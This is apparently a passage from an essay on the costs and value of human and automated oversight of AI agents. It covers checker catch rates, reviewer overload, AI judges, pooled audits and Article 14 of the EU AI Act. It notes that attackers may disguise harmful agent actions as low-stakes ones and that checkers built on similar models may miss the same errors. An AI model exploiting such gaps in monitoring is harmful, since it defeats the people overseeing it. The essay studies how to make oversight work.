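Checking everything can also make the high-stakes checks less effective. If fewer prompts kept a checker at the 17% catch rate that Anthropic's testers had early in a session, each high-stakes check would gain 1.10. If many routine approvals lowered the rate to the testers' later 5%, each high-stakes check would lose 0.10, and the person would add no value on any check.

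Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a related argument about institutions that must review whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Reviewers can examine submissions properly only if the total time needed doesn't exceed the hours available. AI makes submissions easier to produce, and Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid on average.

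Naito proposes limiting how much material reaches reviewers, using features a clerk could count, such as pages and citations. His model uses assumed growth rates. He excludes AI diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because reading scans faster does not increase the number of patients.

He also rejects the reply that weak checks are acceptable if the AI errs less than people do. If the error rate halves while the volume grows fivefold, there are two and a half times as many errors. That is a good reason to track the number of errors as well as the rate. It does not by itself show that people should have done the work, because they might have made more errors on the same cases or left most of them undone.

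Sorting actions by their stakes is easier than guessing which answers are wrong, because a payment or a deletion is recognisable whether or not the agent has made a mistake. The sorting can still fail, since renaming an account can look trivial and still do harm, and attackers will look for harmful actions that the rules class as minor. An organisation can reduce this risk by also checking a random share of the low-stakes actions.

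Automated checks have the advantage that they do not tire and can read everything an agent has done. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of their failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They conclude that an independent AI judge reading that evidence could have caught most of the failures. But they did not test such a judge, and an AI annotated the records. The sample also contained only failures, so the study does not measure how often a judge would raise false alarms on successful runs.

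Naito objects that an automated checker can make mistakes and so needs checking itself, and that a person who signs off on its verdict has certified something nobody reviewed. A company can partly answer this by measuring, on known cases, how often the checker catches errors and how often it wrongly overrides the agent. It cannot do this for kinds of error it has never seen, and a checker built on a similar model may miss the same errors the agent makes.

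Adding software also lowers the value of the human check that follows it. Once the software has removed 60% of the errors, a human check on a high-stakes action has a net value of -0.06 instead of 0.76, even if the person catches 13.6% of the remaining errors. The check would be worthwhile only where the loss from an error exceeds about 11,000. If the person caught 5% of what the software missed, roughly the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, that threshold would be about 30,000. Human approval would then make sense only for a few of the most dangerous actions.

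### Checks that improve the system

The analysis so far counts only a check's benefit to the case being checked, but a caught error can also reveal a fault that affects many later cases. Suppose a clinic has doctors check 500 random scans, where an AI error costs 1,000. Counting only the scans checked, the checks lose about 230 in total. But suppose one fault causes all the AI's errors, and catching any of them would let the clinic fix it for the next 100,000 scans. The fix would prevent 100 errors, and the doctors have about a 6.6% chance of catching at least one error, so the expected gain from the fix is about 6,600.

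The expected gain shrinks quickly if errors have many causes. If the fault is behind only a tenth of the errors, the doctors are a tenth as likely to catch it and the fix is worth a tenth as much, so the expected gain is about 70, which is less than the loss. If 1,000 clinics shared the model and all of them received the fix, the expected gain would be about 68,000. The clinics therefore have a reason to pool their audits, even though auditing might not be worthwhile for a clinic that considers only its own scans.

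*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a general framework for oversight. In the real-time layer, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI's report on a patient. In the systemic layer, people study results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers check that the system meets legal and contractual duties. An AI that reads scans better than every radiologist may leave little for people to correct in real time. For the other two layers, people only need to learn from biopsies and later diagnoses how often the AI was wrong and for which patients, and they can do that without outperforming it on any scan.

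### What European law requires

A company may not be free to drop human oversight when the arithmetic goes against it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to:

- monitor the system for anomalies;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
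- interpret the system's outputs;
- intervene in its operation, and disregard, override or reverse an output.

These duties have not yet taken effect. According to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force that month moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. A doctor may have the power to override an AI but lack the time, information or skill to know when she should. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight then makes her responsible for harm without giving her the means to prevent it. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To do that, a hospital has to measure what its overseers catch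 and what they wrongly reject, which a signature on every report would not show.
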